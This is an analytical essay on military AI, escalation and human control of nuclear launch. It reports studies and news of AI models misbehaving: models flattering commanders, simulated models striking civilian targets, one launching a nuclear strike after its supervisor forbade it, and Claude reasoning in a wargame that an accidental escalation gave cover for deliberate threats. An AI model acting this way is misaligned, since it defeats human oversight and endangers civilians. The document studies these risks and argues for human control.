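### Chinese warnings and language models

Chinese military experts have many of the same worries. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts describing technical obstacles to using AI in war. Such articles are written mostly for colleagues, so they are better evidence of real concern than a speech in Geneva. But an expert who complains that the technology is not ready may want more money to develop it rather than tighter control over its use.

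In 2026, PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, warned that AI models tend to tell users what they want to hear, even when that means endorsing obvious errors. It called this a "severe threat", according to Liu's report for the South China Morning Post, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The newspaper blamed how developers train the models, including their use of human feedback. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the model learns to be agreeable. It added that generative AI was spreading quickly into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, where flattery would make miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely.

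A flattering model causes a different failure from the one at the Patriot console, where the person deferred to the machine. Its answers follow the commander's own view, and the commander may not realise it. Suppose a commander suspects that the enemy will attack from the north and asks the model for an assessment, and the answer supports that suspicion with reasons. The commander now believes that two sources point north, when there is only one. Human judgment is still fully in place, but the model no longer provides the check it was supposed to provide.

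The PLA Daily article passes one of the tests for sincerity fairly well, because it describes a danger in soldiers' work and appeared in a newspaper the army publishes for them. It also fits the party's interest in having commanders who see the battlefield accurately. But it is only one article, and an editor may have run it because it was topical.

American forces have the same kind of software. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists contracts and security clearances that brought large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, into American defence work. Its examples include a version of Meta's Llama that Scale AI adapted for military planning, Anthropic's Claude on a classified network in November 2024, and contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in mid-2025.

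Drinkall tested how such models choose targets by putting GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in charge of countries in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian deaths as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

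The study tested standard commercial models rather than versions that a military had adapted, and developers had replaced them with newer ones by 2026. It also compared the models only with one another, not with staff officers, who also attack wrong targets. The results are best treated as evidence about bad proposals, the e in the formula above, in systems where a person still decides. The fourfold gap between two popular models is perhaps the most useful result, because it means that an official's choice of supplier affects how often an officer will have to reject a bad proposal.

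Newer models are not necessarily safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues put twelve models, including some built for step-by-step reasoning, through simulated crises. Better reasoning did not remove the dangerous behaviour, and in some runs a model launched a nuclear strike after its supervisor had told it not to. Nobody has proposed giving a chatbot that authority, and a simulation may bring out behaviour that a real deployment would not. For operational risk, the ignored order matters more than the type of weapon, because an order to stop only helps if the system follows it. A physical cut-off, such as a separate key that the software needs to release a weapon, works even if the model ignores orders.

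## Strategic risk: escalation that no government chose

Two weapons can each work exactly as designed and still start a fight that neither government wanted, so removing every fault from them would not prevent them from starting a war.

CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) defines strategic risks as increased risks of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war. This includes wars that a government starts deliberately because AI makes it expect to win. Human control does little to prevent such a war, because the people in control want it. Governments have a more selfish reason to worry about automated forces starting, widening or prolonging a conflict against their wishes.

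### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

People who study crises sort escalation by what the government had decided:

| Type | What the government decided | Example with unmanned patrol boats |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody in authority ordered the act | A software fault makes a boat fire |
| Inadvertent | It ordered the act but did not expect the rival to treat it as escalation | The boats escort a survey ship, and the rival thinks a blockade has begun |
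| Deliberate | It ordered the act and knew the rival would treat it as escalation | The boats sink a rival's boat on orders |

Analysts worried about inadvertent escalation long before AI. In a 1990 book, Barry Posen described how NATO might unintentionally damage Soviet nuclear forces in a conventional war and frighten Moscow into using the rest. Chinese military writers have discussed deterring an opponent with limited strikes, which the opponent could easily mistake for the start of a war.

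Autonomous weapons blur the line between accidental and inadvertent escalation. Suppose a government approves a rule that its boats fire at anything that locks a targeting radar on them, and a boat later fires under that rule. The boat did not malfunction and the government had approved the rule, but nobody ordered that particular shot.

### How working weapons can start a fight

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, noted that the growing literature on these weapons covered technology, law and ethics but included comparatively little on global peace and strategic stability. Michael Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) is probably the best-known attempt to fill this gap. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, an abstract of a talk on the same theme, he examines arms races, the stability of deterrence, and escalation in crises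 and wars. He traces the dangers to two features of autonomous weapons: they can act faster, and they leave people less control over battlefield choices.

In a hypothetical case, two rival navies patrol the same strait with unmanned boats. The northern navy's boats lock a targeting radar on anything that comes within two kilometres, as a warning. The southern navy's boats fire at anything that locks a targeting radar on them. Each rule is sensible on its own, and each navy has tested its boats for years, but neither could test them against the other's rules, because those rules are secret. One night the boats meet in fog. Within perhaps forty seconds, a northern boat locks its radar on a southern boat, the southern boat fires a missile, and the northern side fires two back, while the duty officers on both coasts are still working out what the first alarm meant.

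In a slower clash, leaders could have conferred before anyone fired back. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can let a country win faster but can also make it lose faster. A government that thinks it could lose overnight also has less reason to wait before acting.

The northern government must now decide whether the sinking of its boat was deliberate. The southern government says nobody ordered the shot, but it would also say that if it had ordered the shot and wanted to delay retaliation. The wreckage would look the same whether the missile was fired by mistake or on orders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly points out that other states can read a military system's error as a deliberate act, so automated systems, people and incomplete information can together produce an escalation that no AI "decided" on.

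At this point both governments would want to be able to order their boats to cease fire and be sure the boats would stop. They would want this even if they did not care about the rules of war, because fighting at a time and place that neither chose is bad strategy.

Escalation can stop at several points. The boats may be too far apart, their rules may be more cautious, or the governments may choose not to retaliate for the loss of a machine. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing perhaps 150 people was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Machines may make clashes more frequent but also easier for governments to forgive.

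*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which millions of drones guard hostile borders with "red lines" written into their code, and each automatic response crosses the next red line until almost everyone is dead. The scenario is a story rather than a forecast, and it assumes that governments hand over nearly all control before any smaller disaster makes them reconsider.

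### The flash crash and where the comparison fails

Writers often call such a conflict a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Automated trading programs reacted to falling prices by selling, which pushed prices down further. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that some shares fell to as little as one cent and rebounded within minutes. Like those programs, each boat in the strait follows its own rule, which its owner keeps secret, and reacts faster than people can.

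During the flash crash, however, an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades. A flash war would be harder to repair, because nobody can pause two navies at once or undo the sinking of a ship.

A runaway clash between military machines would probably be harder to start than a market crash caused by trading programs. Trading programs all connect to the same few exchanges and react to the same prices within thousandths of a second. Boats have to be within range of one another, take hours to cross a strait and run out of missiles, however fast their software makes decisions. An exchange of fire between machines should therefore end locally unless something, most likely people, spreads it further. A policy brief by Georgetown's CSET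 examines how failures of AI systems could trigger escalation in combination with strategic pressure and human factors. Cyberattacks are an exception because they have few physical limits. A fast exchange of them might reach a network that also carries nuclear warnings, and the state that relies on that network could mistake this for preparation for a first strike.

Trading firms also have more experience of how rival programs interact, because they watch it happen every working day, while rival armed forces hardly ever practise together. The flash crash is good evidence that programs can jointly do something none of their owners wanted, but it is no basis for estimating how often weapons would do so.

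### The battlefield "singularity"

The battlefield "singularity" is the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to keep up with. Reaching it would mean the same loss of control on a larger scale, because commanders would have to leave most decisions to machines. In a podcast interview by Luisa Rodriguez, the guest describes the same tipping point and thinks there are no good answers yet to how anyone would control escalation, or end a war, at superhuman speed.

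An officer who believes in the singularity may conclude that China should get there first. But Bresnick (2024) reports in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* that Chinese defence experts expect AI to make military crises harder for Beijing to control and benefit from. According to a notice by CSET, his employer, many of them fear rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war.

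China may want to avoid unintended escalation out of self-interest. Bresnick writes that China under Xi has taken growing risks at sea, in the air and in space while becoming less willing to manage them responsibly. A government that uses risky patrols to pressure its neighbours needs to be able to stop short of war, or the pressure is useless to it. That makes Chinese experts' worry about unintended escalation more believable, although their leaders may not share it.

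Other Chinese statements are closer to diplomacy. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Zhang Gaosheng, from a research institute under China's foreign ministry, warned in 2025 that AI in nuclear command could lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation.

### Five hundred encounters a year

Rare events become likely when there are enough chances for them to happen. Let p be the chance of an unordered shot in one encounter between rival patrols, and n the number of encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one unordered shot is:

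1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose there are 500 encounters a year, each with a 0.1% chance of an unordered shot, and supervising officers prevent nine in ten of these shots.

| | Chance per encounter | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody supervises | 0.1% | 39% | 99% |
| Officers prevent nine in ten | 0.01% | 5% | 39% |

Supervision greatly reduces the risk in any one year, but over ten years supervised boats run the same risk as unsupervised boats run in one year. Most such shots would not start a war. If one in fifty led to serious fighting, the chance of serious fighting within ten years would be about 10% without supervision and 1% with it.

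All these inputs are invented, and officers may prevent fewer than nine in ten unordered shots. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the Tornado in 2003 was also there to supervise the system. If officers prevent only half of the unordered shots, the yearly chance is still 22%. The encounters may not be independent either, because boats that share a flaw will tend to misfire on the same day.

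When a person intervenes matters more for strategic risk than for operational risk. If the danger is that a faulty fleet will hit its own side, an officer who shuts it down after three bad attacks can still prevent most of the harm. If the danger is war with a nuclear power, the first shot may be enough to start it. In peacetime, strategic risk is therefore a better reason than operational risk to make a person approve each shot at a rival's forces. Once a war is under way, being able to stop the forces matters more. A drone that can't receive a ceasefire order may keep attacking after both governments have agreed to stop fighting.

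### Wargames with people

Researchers have never observed a war between two autonomous forces, so they use wargames to study how one might escalate. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

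RAND called the study exploratory. The game makes inadvertent escalation through speed plausible, but one game can't show how often it would happen. Players who know they are in a study of machine speed may also be quick to conclude that speed matters.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger group of 214 people with national-security backgrounds, in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan, where an aircraft carrier and its escorts faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. They first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers told teams, at random, that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew had much or little training. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then planned their response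 to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

China's attitude affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. With only about twelve teams for each combination of accuracy and training, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But if the finding holds, experienced advisers give little weight to how often a weapon goes wrong when they set the rules for its use. That would weaken the case for relying on people to keep strategic risk down.

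The game tested only the side whose weapon had misfired, and the teams knew that it had. Nobody played a Chinese government that had to decide whether to believe the weapon had malfunctioned.

### Wargames with language models

Researchers have also had language models make decisions for fictional governments in simulated crises, partly because armed forces have begun to use such models as advisers and partly because researchers can repeat the same simulation as often as they want.

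*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations run with five language models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a country for fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

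All five models escalated at the start, even in a neutral scenario with no attack to respond to. In some simulations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers could not find a pattern that predicted it. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training, whose stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it," averaged about twenty.

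Lamparth and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the Taiwan crisis. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities. Avoiding escalation was one of them, but protecting American lives ranked higher, which may explain the result. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

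These results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario of Rivera and colleagues with one small model from the French company Mistral. They changed the instructions slightly, so that the model had to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions disappeared. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut the score by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. That may be right for a careful user, but if a sentence or two of instructions can more than halve the escalation score, a government has to guess a rival's instructions to predict how the rival's model will behave. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the simulated countries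 still achieved their goals when they escalated less.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most relevant study to escalation that nobody chose, because its game included accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides secretly chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also declared an intention, which they did not have to follow. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by up to three rungs. Only the side whose action escalated this way learned that it was an accident.

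Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war but ended up in it twice, after accidents pushed a lesser action to the top of the escalation ladder. In one of these games, it had just described its planned strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets. Models were not always more careful when they knew an escalation was accidental. Claude wrote that its own accident, which its opponent thought was deliberate, might give it cover for deliberate nuclear threats.

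Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The rules explain at least some of this. The side that escalates further in a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a model that escalates may simply be playing well.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a newer test without that reward, presented eight models with 151 written scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. On escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 was in both studies, and in Payne's it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. That rate is far higher, though the two are not directly comparable because a game offers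 many chances to escalate and a single question only one.

Jensen and colleagues found two other things that matter for a government thinking of using a model as an adviser:

- When they asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something non-nuclear in others.
- The models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. That may be bias, or it may be a fair reflection of what the two countries' doctrines say.

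The country where a model was developed did little to predict how often it chose nuclear options. Two Chinese models had the highest and lowest rates, GLM at 23% and ERNIE at 8%, and the American models fell in between.

Smaller changes to the question can also affect how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language used to describe an imaginary crisis, and some models recommended a launch far less often in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) used a game about Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the scenario was about coercion.

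These studies do not show how likely a real crisis is to escalate. The models do not face death or prison, and geography, orders and broken equipment slow real forces down. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and Payne had only 21 games. But the studies do show that a model's advice in a crisis can change with the wording or the country, or even when nothing has changed, so a person has to be able to reject it.

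### Threats that leave something to chance

Perhaps a government should not want full control. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat can work because the person making it is not fully in control. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a threat to start a process that might get out of hand is easier to believe. Schelling later compared this to two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can step onto loose ground, where both might slip, and stay there until the other gives in.

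A government that automates its armed forces risks losing control of escalation. The players in RAND's game seem to have understood this when they changed their systems' autonomy to show resolve. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make even nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

A leader who threatens a rival by raising the risk of war must also be able to hold that risk steady and lower it again. If war will come whatever the rival does, the rival gains nothing by giving in. Boats that nobody can recall don't give the leader that control. The rival also has to notice the threat, and a boat on automatic looks just like one waiting for an officer's approval. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, although his rules penalized backing down.

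Schelling's point gives a leader good reason to run some risk on purpose, but not to give up the ability to stop. It also means that a government may sincerely want control over its forces while hoping its rival doubts that it has it.

### People escalate too

The strategic risk argument for human control is only that a government should decide whether to escalate. Human leaders may seem an odd safeguard, since they have started every war so far, and human control will not prevent escalation that they choose deliberately.

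People cause accidents as well. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days, until the two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded letter. Pilots flew both aircraft, so human control did not prevent the collision. But no other aircraft responded automatically, and diplomats had time to negotiate.

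James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, expects decision-support software to be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it replaces human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. This somewhat overrates human judgment, since a frightened officer can be as quick as any program to conclude that an attack is under way. But people can also guess that the other side has made a mistake, even when no rule covers that case.

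### When a state fears surprise

A government that expects a surprise attack may think it can't afford to wait for a person. How strong this objection is depends on what a delay would cost. Suppose a commander sees what looks like an attack, and let f be the chance that it is false or that nobody ordered it. If he fires back at a false attack, the cost is an unwanted war, W. If he waits during a real attack, the cost is the extra losses from the delay, L. Waiting is better if:

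f × W > (1 − f) × L

If the losses from waiting are a tenth as bad as an unwanted war, a commander should wait whenever the chance of a false alarm is above about 9%. Even if he is 90% sure the attack is real, he does better by waiting. If he would lose the whole fleet by waiting, and that loss is as bad as the unwanted war, he should wait only if the chance of a false alarm is above 50%.

States whose forces would not survive a first strike therefore have the most to gain from automating them. According to NTI, Horowitz makes the same point about nuclear arsenals, arguing that the less secure leaders think their ability to strike back is, the more likely they are to automate. A state with enough money and space can also reduce L by dispersing or hiding its forces. It can let its guns shoot down incoming missiles automatically while still requiring a person to approve any shot at the rival's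 ships.

### Control without trust

Supervising one's own boats does not depend on a rival's promises. Take the 500 encounters again, and suppose that each side's boats account for half of the risk:

| Who supervises | Chance of an unordered shot in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 39% |
| One side only | 24% |
| Both sides | 5% |

A government that acts alone reduces the risk from 39% to 24%, whatever its rival does, so it has a reason to act even if it thinks the rival is lying about its own supervision. But about nine-tenths of the remaining risk then comes from the rival's boats, and the government can't remove that part by itself.

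A government cannot easily check what a rival is doing with military AI. Fujimoto and Benz say there is currently no way to verify that an advanced AI model won't make decisions that end in catastrophic escalation, and they doubt that states could enforce arms control on such models. Still, a government can expect some restraint from a rival it does not trust if both have the same selfish reason to stay in control. For example, a Chinese admiral who fears losing control of his own boats will supervise them whether or not Washington believes he does.

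Distrust also lowers f, because a suspicious commander is more likely to think that an apparent attack is real. He should still wait if L is small, but if L is large, a little more suspicion may make him fire. Distrust makes accidents harder to explain, too. The southern government in the strait can tell the truth about its missile and still not be believed. It would have a better chance if it stopped all its boats where the northern navy could see them, which it can do only if it has kept the ability to stop them.

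This reason for human control is weakest when a state's forces could not survive a short delay, or when its leader wants the rival to fear that events are beyond his control. It is also weak when a state's rival has already automated its own forces and causes nearly all of the risk.

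## Nuclear launch: why the decision is reserved for people

A government with nuclear weapons can bring about its own destruction if it launches them by mistake. If it waits too long to launch, it can lose the weapons or the people who give the orders. Nuclear launch therefore gives it the best reason to keep people in control, and also to fear that they will be dead or too slow when it needs them.

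### Always and never

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to fire when they give a valid order, and never to fire otherwise, whether through an accident, a theft or a rogue officer. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, the political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma because most measures that serve one aim interfere with the other. For example, a coded lock on a warhead stops a crew from using it without permission, but it also stops the crew if everyone who knew the code has died.

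Automation that can start a launch helps ensure that weapons always launch when ordered. A machine doesn't panic or refuse, and it can pass on an order seconds after a missile has destroyed the headquarters. But it also acts whenever its sensors show the conditions it was programmed to detect, even if the sensors are wrong, which makes it harder to ensure that weapons never launch by mistake. A coded lock is automatic too, but it can only prevent a launch, so the risk is that it will block an authorized one.

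How far anyone should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which no radar can measure. Let a be the expected number of real attacks in some period, and b the expected number of false alarms. If the system detects every real attack, then roughly:

chance that an alarm is real = a / (a + b)

Suppose a real attack comes once in a thousand years and a serious false alarm once in ten. About 1% of alarms are then real, so a machine that launched on every alarm would start a hundred wars by mistake for each attack it answered. Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack within a month to 10%. If false alarms stay as frequent as before, an alarm during that month is about 92% likely to be real. The warning screen would look the same in both cases. These numbers are invented, and false alarms probably become more common in a crisis, when forces are on the move and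 operators are nervous.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Officers called an emergency conference to assess the threat. Missile crews went on higher alert, and about ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked the data coming directly from the warning satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and after about six minutes they concluded that there was no attack. Data for a simulated attack had got into the live warning system, and accounts differ on whether someone loaded a training tape or a software test went wrong.

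The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported that one missile had taken off from a base in the United States, and then that four more had followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, had three things to go on:

- The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, and his staff found no fault in it.
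- The officers who watched the satellite's images could not see a missile's flame, though the light was poor for it.
- Ground radars showed nothing, but a missile from America would not come over their horizon for several more minutes.

Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust such a new system. He also said he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty. Investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

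Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war by himself, although popular accounts often say he did. His job was to report attacks, and he controlled no missiles. Even if he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation.

A machine could have handled both false alarms correctly if its programmers had made it wait for a second, independent sensor. The two alarms are therefore better evidence for independent checks, and for allowing enough time to make them, than for human judgment itself. But Petrov also considered what an American attack would look like, which he couldn't have learned from any sensor. Programmers could turn his reasoning into a rule that five missiles don't count as an attack, but they would have to think of it in advance. An enemy who learned of the rule could also begin an attack with five missiles.

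People's reliability in this role is also hard to judge, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and a launch had followed, there might be nobody left to study the failure.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles in Europe and on submarines could kill them within minutes, before they could order a response. Their engineers built a system called Perimeter to make sure that retaliation would follow anyway. It went on duty in 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, and David Hoffman drew heavily on his account in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In that account, Perimeter worked as follows:

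1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, which gave permission in advance for a launch.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, ground shock and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, the authority to launch passed to a small duty crew in a deep bunker.
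5. The crew could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter automated the search for evidence of an attack and the delivery of the order, but the crew still decided whether to launch the command rockets, so they were in the loop by the definitions used here. They were badly placed to disagree, though, because their instructions told them to launch once the three conditions held (permission, explosions and silence), and nearly everything they knew would have come from the system they were supposed to check. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the Tornado had the same difficulty.

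There are conflicting accounts of a fully automatic version. In the early 1990s, the American researcher John Hines interviewed former Soviet officials for a Pentagon-sponsored history. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told him that engineers had designed a version without a crew, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev of the General Staff had turned it down. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the missile forces, instead described a system that sensors could trigger without anyone pressing a button. Yarynich said that the version that went into service always included the crew. All three accounts rely on memory, and no published Soviet document settles the question. It seems more likely than not that Akhromeyev rejected the automatic design, but explanations of why are mostly guesswork.

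If Akhromeyev did reject the automatic version, his decision is some of the best evidence that a government can want human control for its own sake. The Soviet Union distrusted its rival and expected a strike on its leaders. It had no voters to please, and because it made the choice in secret, it gained no diplomatic credit. Relying on a crew also made retaliation less certain, since the crew could hesitate or die.

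Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow his death can wait to see whether an alarm is real, while one who expects to lose the ability to retaliate has to decide while the missiles are in the air. This seems right, and it means some automation can help prevent a mistaken launch as well as ensure retaliation. That benefit depends on the crew, though, and on the sensors not mistaking an earthquake or an accident for an attack.

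The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but do little to deter American ones. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation.

### The proposal for an American version

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who worked on nuclear strategy and taught air force officers, argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between the first warning and the first explosion. A president might soon have too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order before the means of sending it were destroyed. They considered other remedies but thought the United States might need an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces", with responses that leaders had chosen in advance.

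An obvious reply is that the United States does not have to hurry, because some of its missile submarines are always at sea, where an enemy can't easily find them, and they can retaliate hours or days later. In terms of the earlier inequality, the loss from waiting is small compared with the harm from a mistaken war. Lowther and McGiffin fairly answer that submarines are no use if nobody is alive to give them an order, or if the order can't reach them. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether command, rather than the weapons, can survive an attack.

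Governments have dealt with that danger by relying on people who can act if the leader cannot. American presidents have a line of successors and airborne command posts, and declassified documents show that Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. A British prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander opens it only after several checks, which reportedly include whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The letters address the same problem as Perimeter, but the commander can take days to decide. These arrangements carry their own risk, because the leader has to trust the officers who are given this authority.

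Developers would also have to train an AI system on simulated attacks, because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. The false alarm of 1979 was a simulated attack, so such a system might have been more likely than the officers to classify it as real. An enemy, or a third country that wanted a war between the other two, could try to feed the system false signals.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was as keen on military AI as anyone in the department. A few weeks after the article appeared, he said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to use it. No American government has adopted the proposal.

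### Which states are most tempted

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Horowitz wrote with Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, sets out at length his argument that insecure arsenals tempt states to automate. They thought a state that feared a first strike might accept a higher risk of accidents to make its response more certain, and that this could apply more to Russia and North Korea than to the United States.

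The Soviet case fits if "secure" covers the leaders as well as the weapons. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many on submarines and mobile launchers, and still built Perimeter because it feared losing its command.

North Korea is a stronger example. Under a law of September 2022, a strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers command over its nuclear forces. The law does not mention AI or any machine, and "automatically" may only mean that officers are to carry out an existing plan. The threat may also be a bluff. But North Korea, a weak state, is advertising a loss of control that Moscow kept secret, presumably to make enemies think that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent a nuclear strike.

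China has long had a much smaller arsenal than the United States, so it should feel the temptation strongly. It has instead invested in mobile missiles, submarines and hundreds of new silos, and it has agreed with the United States that people should decide on nuclear use. However, the Pentagon says in its annual reports on China that the PLA is also working towards launching on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles arrive. People would still make the decision, but they would have only minutes and would depend heavily on whatever software interprets the warning.

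### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in July 2022, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They pledged to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The promise therefore covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader ("informing") as well as carrying out the order ("executing").

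Britain and the United States have also made similar commitments separately:

- Britain's defence ministry had already promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems.
- The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.
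- In December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

A later president can replace a posture review, but the policy Congress wrote into the defence act for 2025 stands until Congress changes it. That policy only states what AI "should not" do, and it sets no penalty. In 2023, members of both parties proposed a stricter bill that would have denied money for any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

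China took longer to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to people. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of roughly 100 countries adopted a "blueprint for action" with nearly the same nuclear wording as the Western paper. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, China did not sign, and the White House had earlier said China would not make that commitment. Russia was not invited.

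Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, calls it the first such agreement between the two countries. It is narrower than the text China had declined in Seoul because it covers only the decision, not whatever informs it. That may be why China accepted it, although the Seoul document dealt with military AI in general and China could have disliked other parts. The leaders signed nothing, and each government published its own account of the meeting.

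Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was worried that two powers with nuclear weapons and advanced AI might, in the long run, be unable to agree on anything in this area. He said he was not suggesting that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI, according to CEPA, a research institute in Washington.

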